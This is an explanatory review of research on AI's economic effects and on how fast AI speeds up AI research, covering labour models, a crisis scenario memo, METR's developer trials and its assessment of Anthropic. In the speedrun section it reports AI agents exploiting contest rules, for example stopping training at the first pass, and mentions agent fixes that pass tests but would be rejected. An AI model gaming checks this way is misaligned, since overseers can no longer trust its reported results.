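In the extreme case, the economy is 32% larger than it would have been without AI, but workers receive only 45% of it. That equals about 60% of the economy without AI, so total labour income is almost unchanged and owners of capital receive the whole gain. Cognitive workers as a group, including those without jobs, lose 31% of their pay, and other workers gain nearly the same amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transferring about 9% of GDP to cognitive workers, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would make up their loss and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off.

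That result depends on how quickly the economy can add machines, which the model represents with an elasticity of capital supply. At the baseline value of 3, a 1% higher return on capital increases the supply of capital by 3%. The table shows the extreme scenario's results with other values.

| Elasticity of capital supply | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Average wage, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
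| 1 | +21% | −9% |
| 3 (baseline) | +32% | +10% |
| 6 | +37% | +18% |
| Unlimited | +43% | +30% |

When machines are scarce, their owners can charge more for them, and the gain that would have gone to wages goes to the owners as rent. In the substantial scenario, the average wage also falls 1.6% below its no-AI path at an elasticity of 1.

The baseline of 3 looks generous. Korinek and colleagues concede that it is higher than five years of saving at past rates would imply, but argue that AI mostly needs computing equipment, which investors around the world finance and builders can finish in a year or two. Capital in their model is worth about 3.5 years of output, 5% of it wears out each year, and in the extreme scenario it ends up 56% above its no-AI path. To get there from mid-2026, the United States would have to invest roughly three quarters of its output, compared with about a quarter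 on the no-AI path. The substantial scenario needs close to 40%. These investment shares are a rough calculation from the paper's numbers, because the paper does not specify how output divides between consumption and investment. Foreign money could finance part of this investment. Even so, growth of 15% by 2030 seems to need more new equipment than the country could plausibly build or import by then, which makes the rows with less capital and lower wages more relevant than their place in a robustness check suggests.

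The second check varies how fast pay adjusts. In the baseline, the gap between the actual cognitive wage and the market-clearing wage halves in a year. If pay adjusted at once, cognitive wages in the extreme scenario would end up 42% below their no-AI path and only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If the gap took about seven years to halve, their wages would be 3% above that path and 24% of them would be unemployed. Economists don't agree on this speed. Employers rarely cut the pay of people they keep, which suggests slow adjustment, but pay for new hires moves almost one for one with productivity. The headline figure of nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed therefore lies between an outcome where the loss falls mostly on wages and one where it falls mostly on jobs.

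### No shortage of buyers by construction

The model assumes that firms sell all they can produce. The economists state that they leave out the feedback in which job losses reduce demand and lead to more job losses. The model also has no debt, banking system or business cycle. Its 11.9% unemployment rate therefore comes from slow job search and slow pay cuts, not from weak demand.

This means the extreme scenario is not evidence against a demand slump, and it may understate unemployment. In Fornaro and Wolf's slump, capital income stays at 40 whatever its share of output. With the extreme scenario's capital share of 55%, output would then fall from 100 to 73, whereas Korinek and colleagues have it rising by a third. Neither number is a forecast. The calculation ignores the investment boom that the scenario needs, which would more than fill the gap while it lasted. But the calculation shows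 that the larger the shift of income to capital, the more output depends on somebody spending that income.

### What the public expects

In August 2026, the survey company Morning Consult asked 10,980 American adults five questions for the paper: when AI would match a professional at each of eight tasks, how often people would use it, whether it would work alone, how much time it saves, and how long someone who lost a job to AI would need to find work in a new occupation. Opinions varied widely. Nearly a quarter of respondents thought AI could already build and maintain a software product, and 39% expected it to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40% said it never would.

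Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately on the answers of each of the 3,259 people who had answered every question about 2030. The median results were GDP 8.6% above the no-AI path and unemployment of 4.6%, close to the substantial scenario. Respondents did not forecast these figures themselves, and the match is weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, the model's gain for 2030 was based on answers about how much time today's AI saves. Second, people expected more of AI in general than in their own jobs. The median cognitive worker's answers about the eight tasks put 71% of cognitive work within AI's reach by 2030, but the median answer about their own hours was 27%. Using the lower figure would put AI's reach at about 17% of all tasks, below even the modest scenario.

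### A crisis told from 2028

Citrini Research's story has everything that the Anthropic model leaves out. Citrini Research's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026) takes the form of a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. Unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies has lost 38% since October 2026. The preface calls it a scenario and not a prediction. The chain of events runs as follows:

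1. In late 2025, AI coding tools become good enough for companies to build software that they used to buy. By the summer of 2026 they are using the threat to win discounts of 30% from suppliers.
2. Software companies that charge per user lose money again when their customers lay people off, because a firm that cuts 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its licences. They respond by cutting their own staff and buying AI with the savings.
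3. In early 2027, AI agents that shop for people remove the profits of middlemen. Estate agents' commissions, delivery apps' fees and card charges all shrink.
4. Laid-off professionals take worse jobs. A product manager on 180,000 dollars ends up driving for Uber on 45,000, and the new arrivals push down pay in service work too.
5. Spending falls, and firms with weaker sales buy more AI to protect their margins. Loans to software companies start to default in mid-2027, markets crash in November, and lenders begin to doubt the 13 trillion dollar mortgage market.

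Citrini Research calls this a feedback loop with no natural brake. The loop is the same as in Chen's displacement spiral, but with specific names and dates. In the memo, Citrini also addresses the usual reply that new jobs will appear. It argues that every earlier new job needed a person to do it, whereas AI would be improving at the tasks people would move to.

Some of the memo's own figures, however, point to forces that would limit the slump. In one example, a company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI changes to $70 million and $20 million. Workers lose $30 million, of which half goes to AI suppliers and half to the company's owners. At the spending rates used earlier, 90 cents of each wage dollar and 40 cents of each dollar of profit, workers spend $27 million less and owners spend $6 million more. The effect on domestic spending then depends on what the AI suppliers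 do with their $15 million. If they spend all of it at home on data centres and staff, domestic spending falls by only $6 million. If it all goes to chip makers in Taiwan and Korea, whose economies flourish in the story, it falls by $21 million. In the memo, the big cloud companies still invest $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter during the slump, which suggests that a good part of the money does get spent.

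Cutting out middlemen would also offset some of the slump in the memo's scenario. When the commission on a 400,000 dollar house falls from 2.5% to 1%, the 6,000 dollars saved can be spent on something else. The middlemen's shareholders and staff lose that income, but buyers gain it, and ordinary buyers tend to spend more of an extra dollar than shareholders do. The ten-year interest rate on government debt also falls from 4.3% to 3.2% in the scenario, which would make mortgages and factories cheaper to finance. A slump is still possible. The memo's strongest argument is about debt, because cheaper deliveries can't rescue a borrower with a fixed payment and a quarter of their old salary. The memo is also less apocalyptic than its reputation. Its closing lines, which james22 copied to an investors' forum in *The 2028 global intelligence crisis*, acknowledge that "repricing is not the same as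 collapse" and that the economy can find a new equilibrium.

### The market's reaction and the two firms

The memo appeared on Sunday 22 February 2026, and share prices fell that week. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) says this may have been the first dip that a self-published work of fiction helped to cause. Linas's *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a newsletter on financial technology, credits the memo with moving the Dow Jones index by 821 points. It adds that IBM lost nearly 13% and DoorDash, a delivery company that the memo names as a victim, lost 6.6%. One day's prices cannot separate the memo's effect from that of other news, so Bloomberg's claim that the memo was a partial cause is safer. If the memo did move prices, that shows investors were nervous, not that its story is likely.

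James van Geelen, who runs Citrini Research, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor, wrote the scenario, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. Van Geelen had already told a podcast in April 2025 that a sword of Damocles hung over white-collar employees, according to Fortune (2026). His firm publishes research for investors on share themes and global trading, so a dramatic scenario attracts subscribers whichever way the economy goes. Citrini (2026) promises readers that they will never have to ask "what's the trade?" In April the firm wrote that it had held investments since 2023 in electrical-grid suppliers, which profit from data-centre construction.

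Citadel Securities, which replied within three days, is a market maker, a firm that makes money by quoting prices at which it will buy and sell securities. It sent its reply to institutional clients with a notice that it was not investment research. The two firms' business interests don't make their arguments wrong, but neither text went through the checks that an academic paper does. Anthropic also has an interest, since it sells the technology whose effects its economists model and supplied some of the usage data behind their assumptions.

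### Citadel Securities' reply, claim by claim

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, presented the firm's reply to the memo as a decisive refutation. Some of the reply's criticisms are sound, but several of its arguments address a different question from the one the memo raised.

Citadel Securities notes that economists struggle to predict employment even two months ahead, so the memo's detailed path of job losses to 2028 deserves little confidence. That is a good reason to ignore the memo's dates, and an equally good reason to doubt the firm's own suggestion that AI might be just enough to offset ageing populations, climate change and retreating trade, and so keep growth near 2%.

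**The labour market looks healthy.** In February 2026 unemployment was 4.28%, job postings for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier, and data-centre projects were adding construction jobs. These figures are evidence against the claim that mass displacement had already begun. They do little to test the memo's scenario, in which postings for software jobs fall sharply only at the end of 2026 and unemployment soars after that.

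**People are starting businesses.** Applications to form new companies were rising quickly, which the firm offers as a sign of income and investment that could replace lost wages. But the rise is also consistent with the memo, because people who have lost jobs register businesses too, and the memo describes dozens of cheap start-ups undercutting the established delivery apps.

**AI will help workers more than replace them.** The firm compares AI to Microsoft Office, which many expected to replace office workers but which made them more useful. It adds that much work is physical, supervisory or personal, and that concerns about liability and trust slow the automation of the rest. The point about liability and trust is sound. The comparison with Office is weaker, because a spreadsheet can't carry out an assignment by itself. Korinek and colleagues cite Anthropic's usage data, in which people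 already appear to hand over whole tasks in about half of the use of Claude's chat service and about three quarters of its use through other companies' software.

**Human wants are elastic.** In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week by the early twenty-first century. Productivity rose about as he expected, but people chose to consume more instead of working much less. This is the firm's best historical argument against permanent mass unemployment. It doesn't address the memo's main claim that people will lack the income to buy what they want, because Keynes was wrong about what people do with higher pay.

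Democracies facing mass displacement of workers would probably tax, spend and regulate to soften it. The memo argues that they would act too late, and Chen's estimate that a new transfer programme would take one to three years supports that worry more than it reassures.

The remaining arguments are that adoption follows an S-curve and that scarce computing power would make AI expensive if firms tried to replace everybody. Both concern speed, and they weaken the memo's case most because its loop depends on firms acting within months. The accounting argument rules out less than the firm claims, as the previous section explained.

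### Where the two exercises part

The extreme scenario and the memo arrive at similar unemployment, which hides how little they have in common.

| | Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Citrini Research |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 11.9% in 2030 | 10.2% in June 2028 |
| New work for people | None in cognitive jobs | Some, far outnumbered and badly paid |
| Pay in manual and service jobs | Up by a third | Down |
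| Firms' savings on wages | Income for owners of a much larger capital stock | Spent on more AI, while total costs shrink |
| Sales | Firms sell everything they make | Consumers cut back, and firms automate further |
| Debt and share prices | Left out | Turn a slump into a financial crisis |
| Government | Left out | Acts too late |

The Anthropic model and the memo disagree most clearly about pay outside the office. In the model, demand for electricians grows with the economy but few displaced professionals become electricians, so electricians' wages jump. In the memo, many professionals move into driving and delivery, and wages there fall. Both can happen, since training as an electrician takes years, while driving for Uber requires little more than a driving licence. The model treats all these occupations as one group with one wage, so it can't show wages rising in some and falling in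 others. The memo focuses on the easiest jobs to enter and generalises from them, but it also says that openings in construction, health care and the trades held up.

The deeper difference is in their assumptions about investment and demand. Korinek and colleagues assume that a higher return always attracts more capital and that everything produced is sold, so a fall in the labour share makes the economy richer and more unequal. Citrini Research assumes that investment, cheaper goods and lower interest rates will not make up for lost wages. Evidence on AI's abilities can't show which assumptions are right, because extremely capable AI is compatible with either outcome, as Bloch's companion piece also illustrates.

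### The memo's dates

Few of the memo's claims about 2026 can be checked yet, because real figures for most of them will arrive only from October onwards. In its scenario for October 2026, the S&P 500 is close to 8,000 and the Nasdaq is above 30,000. The software company ServiceNow announces a 15% cut in staff with its third-quarter results, and job openings in the United States are below 5.5 million, down 15% in a year. Job postings in software, finance and consulting then fall in November and December.

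The evidence so far matches the memo only in part. Coding tools did leap forward in late 2025, when the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic began. Investment has also boomed. Citadel Securities' figure of 650 billion dollars for 2026 comes to about 160 billion a quarter, already within the range the memo gives for 2027. Damage to workers is much harder to find. In the memo, layoffs caused by AI begin in early 2026 and real wages fall for most of the year, but in September Korinek and colleagues described the effects of AI on the overall labour market as relatively muted, with mixed evidence on starting pay in exposed occupations.

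Stable figures would not refute the memo yet, because its unemployment rate barely changes in 2026 and the crash comes a year later. The three Anthropic scenarios also start from the same figures in mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence between them comes after 2027. An unemployment rate near 4% this winter would fit all of them.

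## Experiments on AI in software and research work

The models and scenarios so far all depend on an estimate of how much AI speeds up the work it helps with. For AI research, Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence, so they used a staff survey. A randomised trial should give better evidence because the tasks on which people are allowed to use AI are chosen at random, so people can't reserve it for the easy ones. METR has run two such trials with software developers. In the first, AI slowed them down. By the second, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made the comparison unreliable.

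### METR's two trials

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. The programmers listed real tasks, such as bug fixes, which took two hours on average. The researchers then randomly decided, for each of the 246 tasks, whether the programmer could use AI. Because the programmers defined the tasks beforehand, splitting one task into several or writing longer code with AI could not inflate the result, as it can in studies that count lines of code or contributions.

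The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% time saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also had five years of experience with their projects, which had more than a million lines of code, so they had little to gain from a tool that lacked their knowledge of the code. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small or unfamiliar projects. Most developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several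 generations old, so the slowdown is mainly of historical interest. The misjudgement still matters because much of the evidence on AI's effect on research comes from people estimating their own speed.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both results are consistent with no effect, since the margin of error runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

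METR thinks both figures probably understate the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants said they held some tasks back for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI might cut eight of them to 9.5 hours and the other two to one hour. AI would save 22% of the time across all ten, but METR would measure a saving of only 5% if the developer kept the two that AI speeds up most out of the trial.

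METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Some developers now had an AI agent do one task while they did another, so they could not say how long either had taken.

Nobody knows how large the bias is. A forum post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), puts METR's overall speed-up at 6%, or 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers, though its author deliberately chose values that favour large gains. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the new data suggest "material acceleration". METR is probably right about the direction, but in February it called the same data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

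METR is considering other designs. Shorter trials at higher pay would lose fewer participants but cover less of their ordinary work. Randomly assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI would prevent developers from holding back individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. As AI improves, it becomes harder to find developers willing to work without it.

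### Speed, value and self-reports

Surveys avoid this problem because respondents don't have to give anything up. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, and published the results in May. It asked separately about speed (how long the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more their work was worth to their team). The median answers were 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question.

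The gains in speed and value differ because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher uses AI to finish in a 40-hour week what would have taken 120 hours without it, a threefold gain in speed. Without AI, she would have done only 40 hours' worth of that work. If the other 80 hours' worth went on things like interactive charts, which are worth a quarter as much per hour, her week was worth 60 hours of her old work, a 1.5-fold gain in value.

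Even the figures for value may be too high. Respondents thought AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Becker and colleagues were measuring a slowdown at that time, though among different people. METR's own staff, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR examined the seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could find public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be over-represented.

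The first trial gives a rough idea of how much to discount such answers. The developers in it believed they were 1.25 times as fast with AI but were 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, the fourfold uplift they reported would fall to about 2.7, and the strength of the research loop in Cunningham's calculation would fall from 0.56 to 0.40. But the error may well have changed since early 2025, as the tools improved and people got used to them.

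Automatic scoring can also exaggerate how well AI agents perform. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives agents real bugs to fix and runs tests on their solutions. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' solutions that passed the tests.

### What $10,000 buys from an agent

In July, METR (2026) proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon" on a problem, which is the budget at which the agent and a human expert make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than the expert only on smaller budgets. The measure relies on neither opinions nor a group working without AI.

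METR estimated how much human work went into the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. Two of the most prolific contributors told METR that six of their steps, which together saved 9.8%, had taken about 140 hours. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind each step from the code for that step, then raised those estimates by 58% because they were lower than what the contributors remembered. This gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% saved, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

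This estimate is probably too low. METR left out about 500 further hours that one contributor had spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas, as well as the work behind published papers that some steps drew on. The $2,500 figure applies to the contest since January 2025. Before then, when contributors mostly borrowed known techniques, each 1% cost them only about $200. Surprisingly, the cost has held steady since the jump, although METR doubts that this would continue over a wider range of improvement.

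Six AI models then started from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds, with 32 chips and up to $10,000 each. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR ran the code again. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. At METR's rate, $10,000 spent on people would have produced a 4% gain.

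The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Cost of a 1% gain by people | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 (METR's estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If METR has underestimated the human cost, agents are better value than its main figures suggest. But even the highest horizon is much smaller than the roughly $250,000 of human work that METR estimates has gone into the contest.

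The contest's maintainer also reviewed the agents' changes. Those he would have accepted preserved about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. He liked a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 had found by examining its own timing logs, but called most of the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". Other changes exploited the rules, for example by stopping training the first time the model reached the required quality.

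Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a better set-up would make agents much cheaper but doubts it would improve the best results they could achieve. The human contributors mostly tested ideas on a single chip, and one said they were limited by ideas rather than computing power.

The newest models may do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, and the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 shows how quickly such results go out of date. But the better models' gains rose roughly with the logarithm of spending, the same weak return that Naam found in teams of agents.

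### Apples within reach

One explanation for these curves is that an agent quickly finds the improvements it is capable of finding and then runs out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, described this in April. The possible improvements to an algorithm are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them but pick slowly, while agents pick quickly but only up to a certain height. The share of apples left on the tree is

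*s* × e^(−*hH* − *aA*) + (1 − *s*) × e^(−*hH*)

where *s* is the share within the agents' reach, *H* and *A* are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and *h* and *a* are the rates at which each finds apples. Agents appear only in the first term, so no amount of spending on them touches the second.

Suppose people alone pick half of the remaining apples every month, and agents can reach 30% of the apples left now. The agents pick that 30% in a few days, which saves people about two weeks of work. Another thousand agents would add nothing. People then go on picking half of what is left each month, so the agents have provided a one-time gain without making later progress faster. In the models of the research loop described earlier, by contrast, better AI permanently speeds up research.

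Cunningham and Shetty put the jump for agents of March 2026 at between a week and a month of professional work. Their examples include an agent that Andrej Karpathy left running for about two days on his own code for training a small model. It tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by 11%. Karpathy said the improvements were real and he had missed them, but that they were not yet novel research.

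Easy improvements can still add up to large gains. In April, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records of the speedrun by how original the idea was. Shallow or moderately original ideas accounted for about a 21-fold speed-up, out of 31-fold in total. AI agents shared credit for four records, none of them deep, but most of the recent human records were no deeper. One agent noticed that the program had been silently ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months.

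Progress can also sustain itself in the model. If each new AI learns from the apples already picked, its reach grows, and whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how many apples hang just above the old limit. For example, if picking another 1% of the apples raises the next AI's reach by two notches, and each notch holds 0.6% of the apples, every generation climbs 1.2 times as far as the one before. If each notch holds only 0.4%, every climb is a fifth shorter than the last. Nobody knows how the apples are spread, and Cunningham and Shetty call this part of the model a proof of concept.

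They also leave out some things that would help agents. In reality, a deep human discovery often creates new easy improvements for agents to make, and people use AI in their own work. Since laboratories release new models every few months, a series of one-off jumps could also look like steady acceleration.

### Research questions without a score

The speedrun suits agents because they can see at once from the time whether a change worked. Much research has no such immediate measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of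 AI use, a separate budget for chips and full internet access. One of the researchers behind each original paper then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They did not get stuck in errors they could not fix, although nine of eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues had asked beforehand expected them to. But the two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

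Both agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those the human researchers had started with, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it wanted could work. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which repeated one of the projects, made the opposite mistake and used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, and its paper had most of the same faults.

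Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The detailed complaints make bias an unlikely explanation for scores this low. The result's importance for the research loop is less clear because, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how much of the work at AI companies is open-ended and how much consists of improving a score. Agents have done much better at improving scores. Prime Intellect, an AI company, reported that its agents beat the human baseline it had set on the NanoGPT speedrun.

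Low prices could also make up for a low success rate. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that on the longest tasks current models can complete half the time, they cost about 3% as much as a person. Each success then costs about 6% as much, so a laboratory could afford many failures if it could cheaply identify the successes. AI reviewers might do that, and companies could then also train agents on their verdicts. In this experiment, the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft in fifteen rounds of revision. But since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell whether it recognises quality or would reject any paper.

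### Randomised trials in other work

Outside software, AI mostly helps too, but the gain depends on who uses it and what researchers measure. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave customer-service staff at the Chinese retailer Alibaba an assistant that drafts a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. The staff finished chats sooner and received higher ratings, but customers were as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. The firm therefore settled about the same share of problems in less time, which is a real gain but a smaller one than the higher ratings suggest.

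Weaker staff gained most. Among the top fifth, speed improved but ratings fell and more customers came back for more help. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the way skilled staff handle several chats at once. They don't attribute the decline to blind trust in the assistant, because these employees used it less than others did. The trial seems to date from around the start of 2024, so it tested a much older kind of AI than the experiments on agents did.

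Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, also found larger gains for people who start behind. They gave 1,174 adults a business problem online, with or without an AI assistant. Everyone did better with the assistant, and people with less education improved most. All participants then did another exercise without AI, and differences in education still mattered. The assistant therefore seems to have narrowed the gap in output more than the gap in skill.

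Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found that AI can create a new gap between people who use it well and people who don't. They had people teach themselves a technical subject, some with a chatbot and some with ordinary materials. The chatbot raised the average score. Skill at questioning the AI and checking its answers predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People without that skill gained little, and some did worse than they would have without AI.

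These results are compatible if AI mainly supplies knowledge that a person lacks and the person still has to recognise a bad answer. But a task that takes an hour or two, on a problem that an employer or experimenter has already chosen, leaves out much of what managers and researchers do.

### From one task to a laboratory or an economy

Multiplying the result for one task by the number of people or agents doing it does not give the total gain. Each agent in METR's speedrun test had 32 chips to itself, which no laboratory could provide to each of tens of thousands of agents. Two agents may also find the same improvement. At Alibaba, one employee's speed did not directly affect another's, which made for a clean experiment, but engineers in a laboratory have to wait for one another's reviews.

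The most common arrangement, in which researchers direct agents and use their results, is the least tested. METR expects a well-chosen combination of researchers and agents to outperform either alone, although its first trial shows that this isn't guaranteed. To measure the effect of this arrangement, a laboratory would have to give AI to some research teams and withhold it from others for months, so that the teams with AI had time to reorganise their work around it. METR calls an experiment comparing researchers with and without AI "very informative" but difficult to organise. The developers who would not give up AI for a few tasks at $50 an hour are unlikely to give it up for a whole project, and a company competing with rivals has little reason to ask them to.

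It is hard to infer effects on the whole economy from a trial, because it compares workers who face the same prices, wages and hiring policy. If Alibaba responded to faster chats by employing fewer people, both groups could lose jobs, and the measured difference between them might not change.

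## Records from inside AI companies

AI laboratories are unlikely to run the months-long trial that would measure how much AI speeds up their research, but they do keep records of each model's scores, the computing power that went into it and how heavily staff use AI. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to many of these records. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment is the best evidence so far on the first link in the chain, from better AI to faster AI research.

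### What METR saw

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the project, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and studied the benchmark scores of unreleased models, the progress of each stage of training, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR did not test the unreleased models or ask to.

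The internal models greatly affect the result. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi says that including the internal models defeats the argument that Anthropic made one big jump with its Mythos models and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument is possible when only the public models are counted.

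Anthropic had the right to redact the published version and did so heavily. METR could still list what was missing, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also turned down a few requests for data. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR could lose access in future if it criticised the redactions. These are reasons for some caution, but METR's other findings were not favourable to the company.

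In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic described the gain in research speed from AI as significant but still less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR also read, gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

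The difference between "almost two" and "not yet two" matters because Anthropic's safety rules set a warning threshold for how much AI speeds up its research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's public claim this time was, if anything, too modest, even though the company was preparing to list its shares in November and might have been expected to exaggerate its progress for investors. Perhaps this is because a company that is publicly calling for a slowdown has reasons to play down its own speed. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its safety rules.

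### How solid is "twice as fast"?

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its main measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Going from 10 to 19 points a year on such an index, for example, would mean improving 1.9 times as fast.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa notes, it covers only the error in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. METR also tried other assumptions about how difficulty varies across the test questions, and most fitted the data about equally well.

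| Version of the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, with the newest unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without those models | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of questions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 quite possible |

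All of these estimates are above one, so some acceleration is likely, but its size is much less certain. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project accepted the estimate of about two.

METR offers two explanations for the third row, which Bot Mutiny reports. Anthropic's scores before late 2025 may have understated how good its models were, so that part of the later rise was the scores catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison with them misleading. The first explanation could account for the whole gap, because 1.9 falls to about 1.4 if Anthropic's true pace before October 2025 was a third faster than its scores suggest.

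An earlier essay by forecastingaifutures, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, suggested instead that Anthropic might optimise more heavily for the benchmarks it uses internally, which would inflate its scores. It also raised the possibility that Claude Mythos Preview was simply a bigger model, so the jump that came with it would not be repeated. METR's access helps with this second objection. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, and the newer models made a lasting change of pace look more plausible than a single jump. The objection about tuning is harder to dismiss, because outsiders can't run the unreleased models on other tests.

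The index consists of well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. METR lists this as one reason the figure may be too high, and says it is unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader, messier work. This distinction between narrow and broad capabilities matters more for the economy than whether the right multiple is 1.5 or 2.

The figure may also be too low. Some of the growth rates METR saw had risen further in recent months, and gains on the index have sometimes understated gains in practical usefulness. Benchmarks also become less sensitive as models approach full marks, since a model that already answers 95% of the questions correctly has little room to improve its score. Anthropic said in its August report that its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate in this way, according to Benzinga (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving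 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty in METR's tests of public models, where the skills relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

The result surprised many people who follow this closely. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because research gets harder and much of AI progress comes from larger training runs. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

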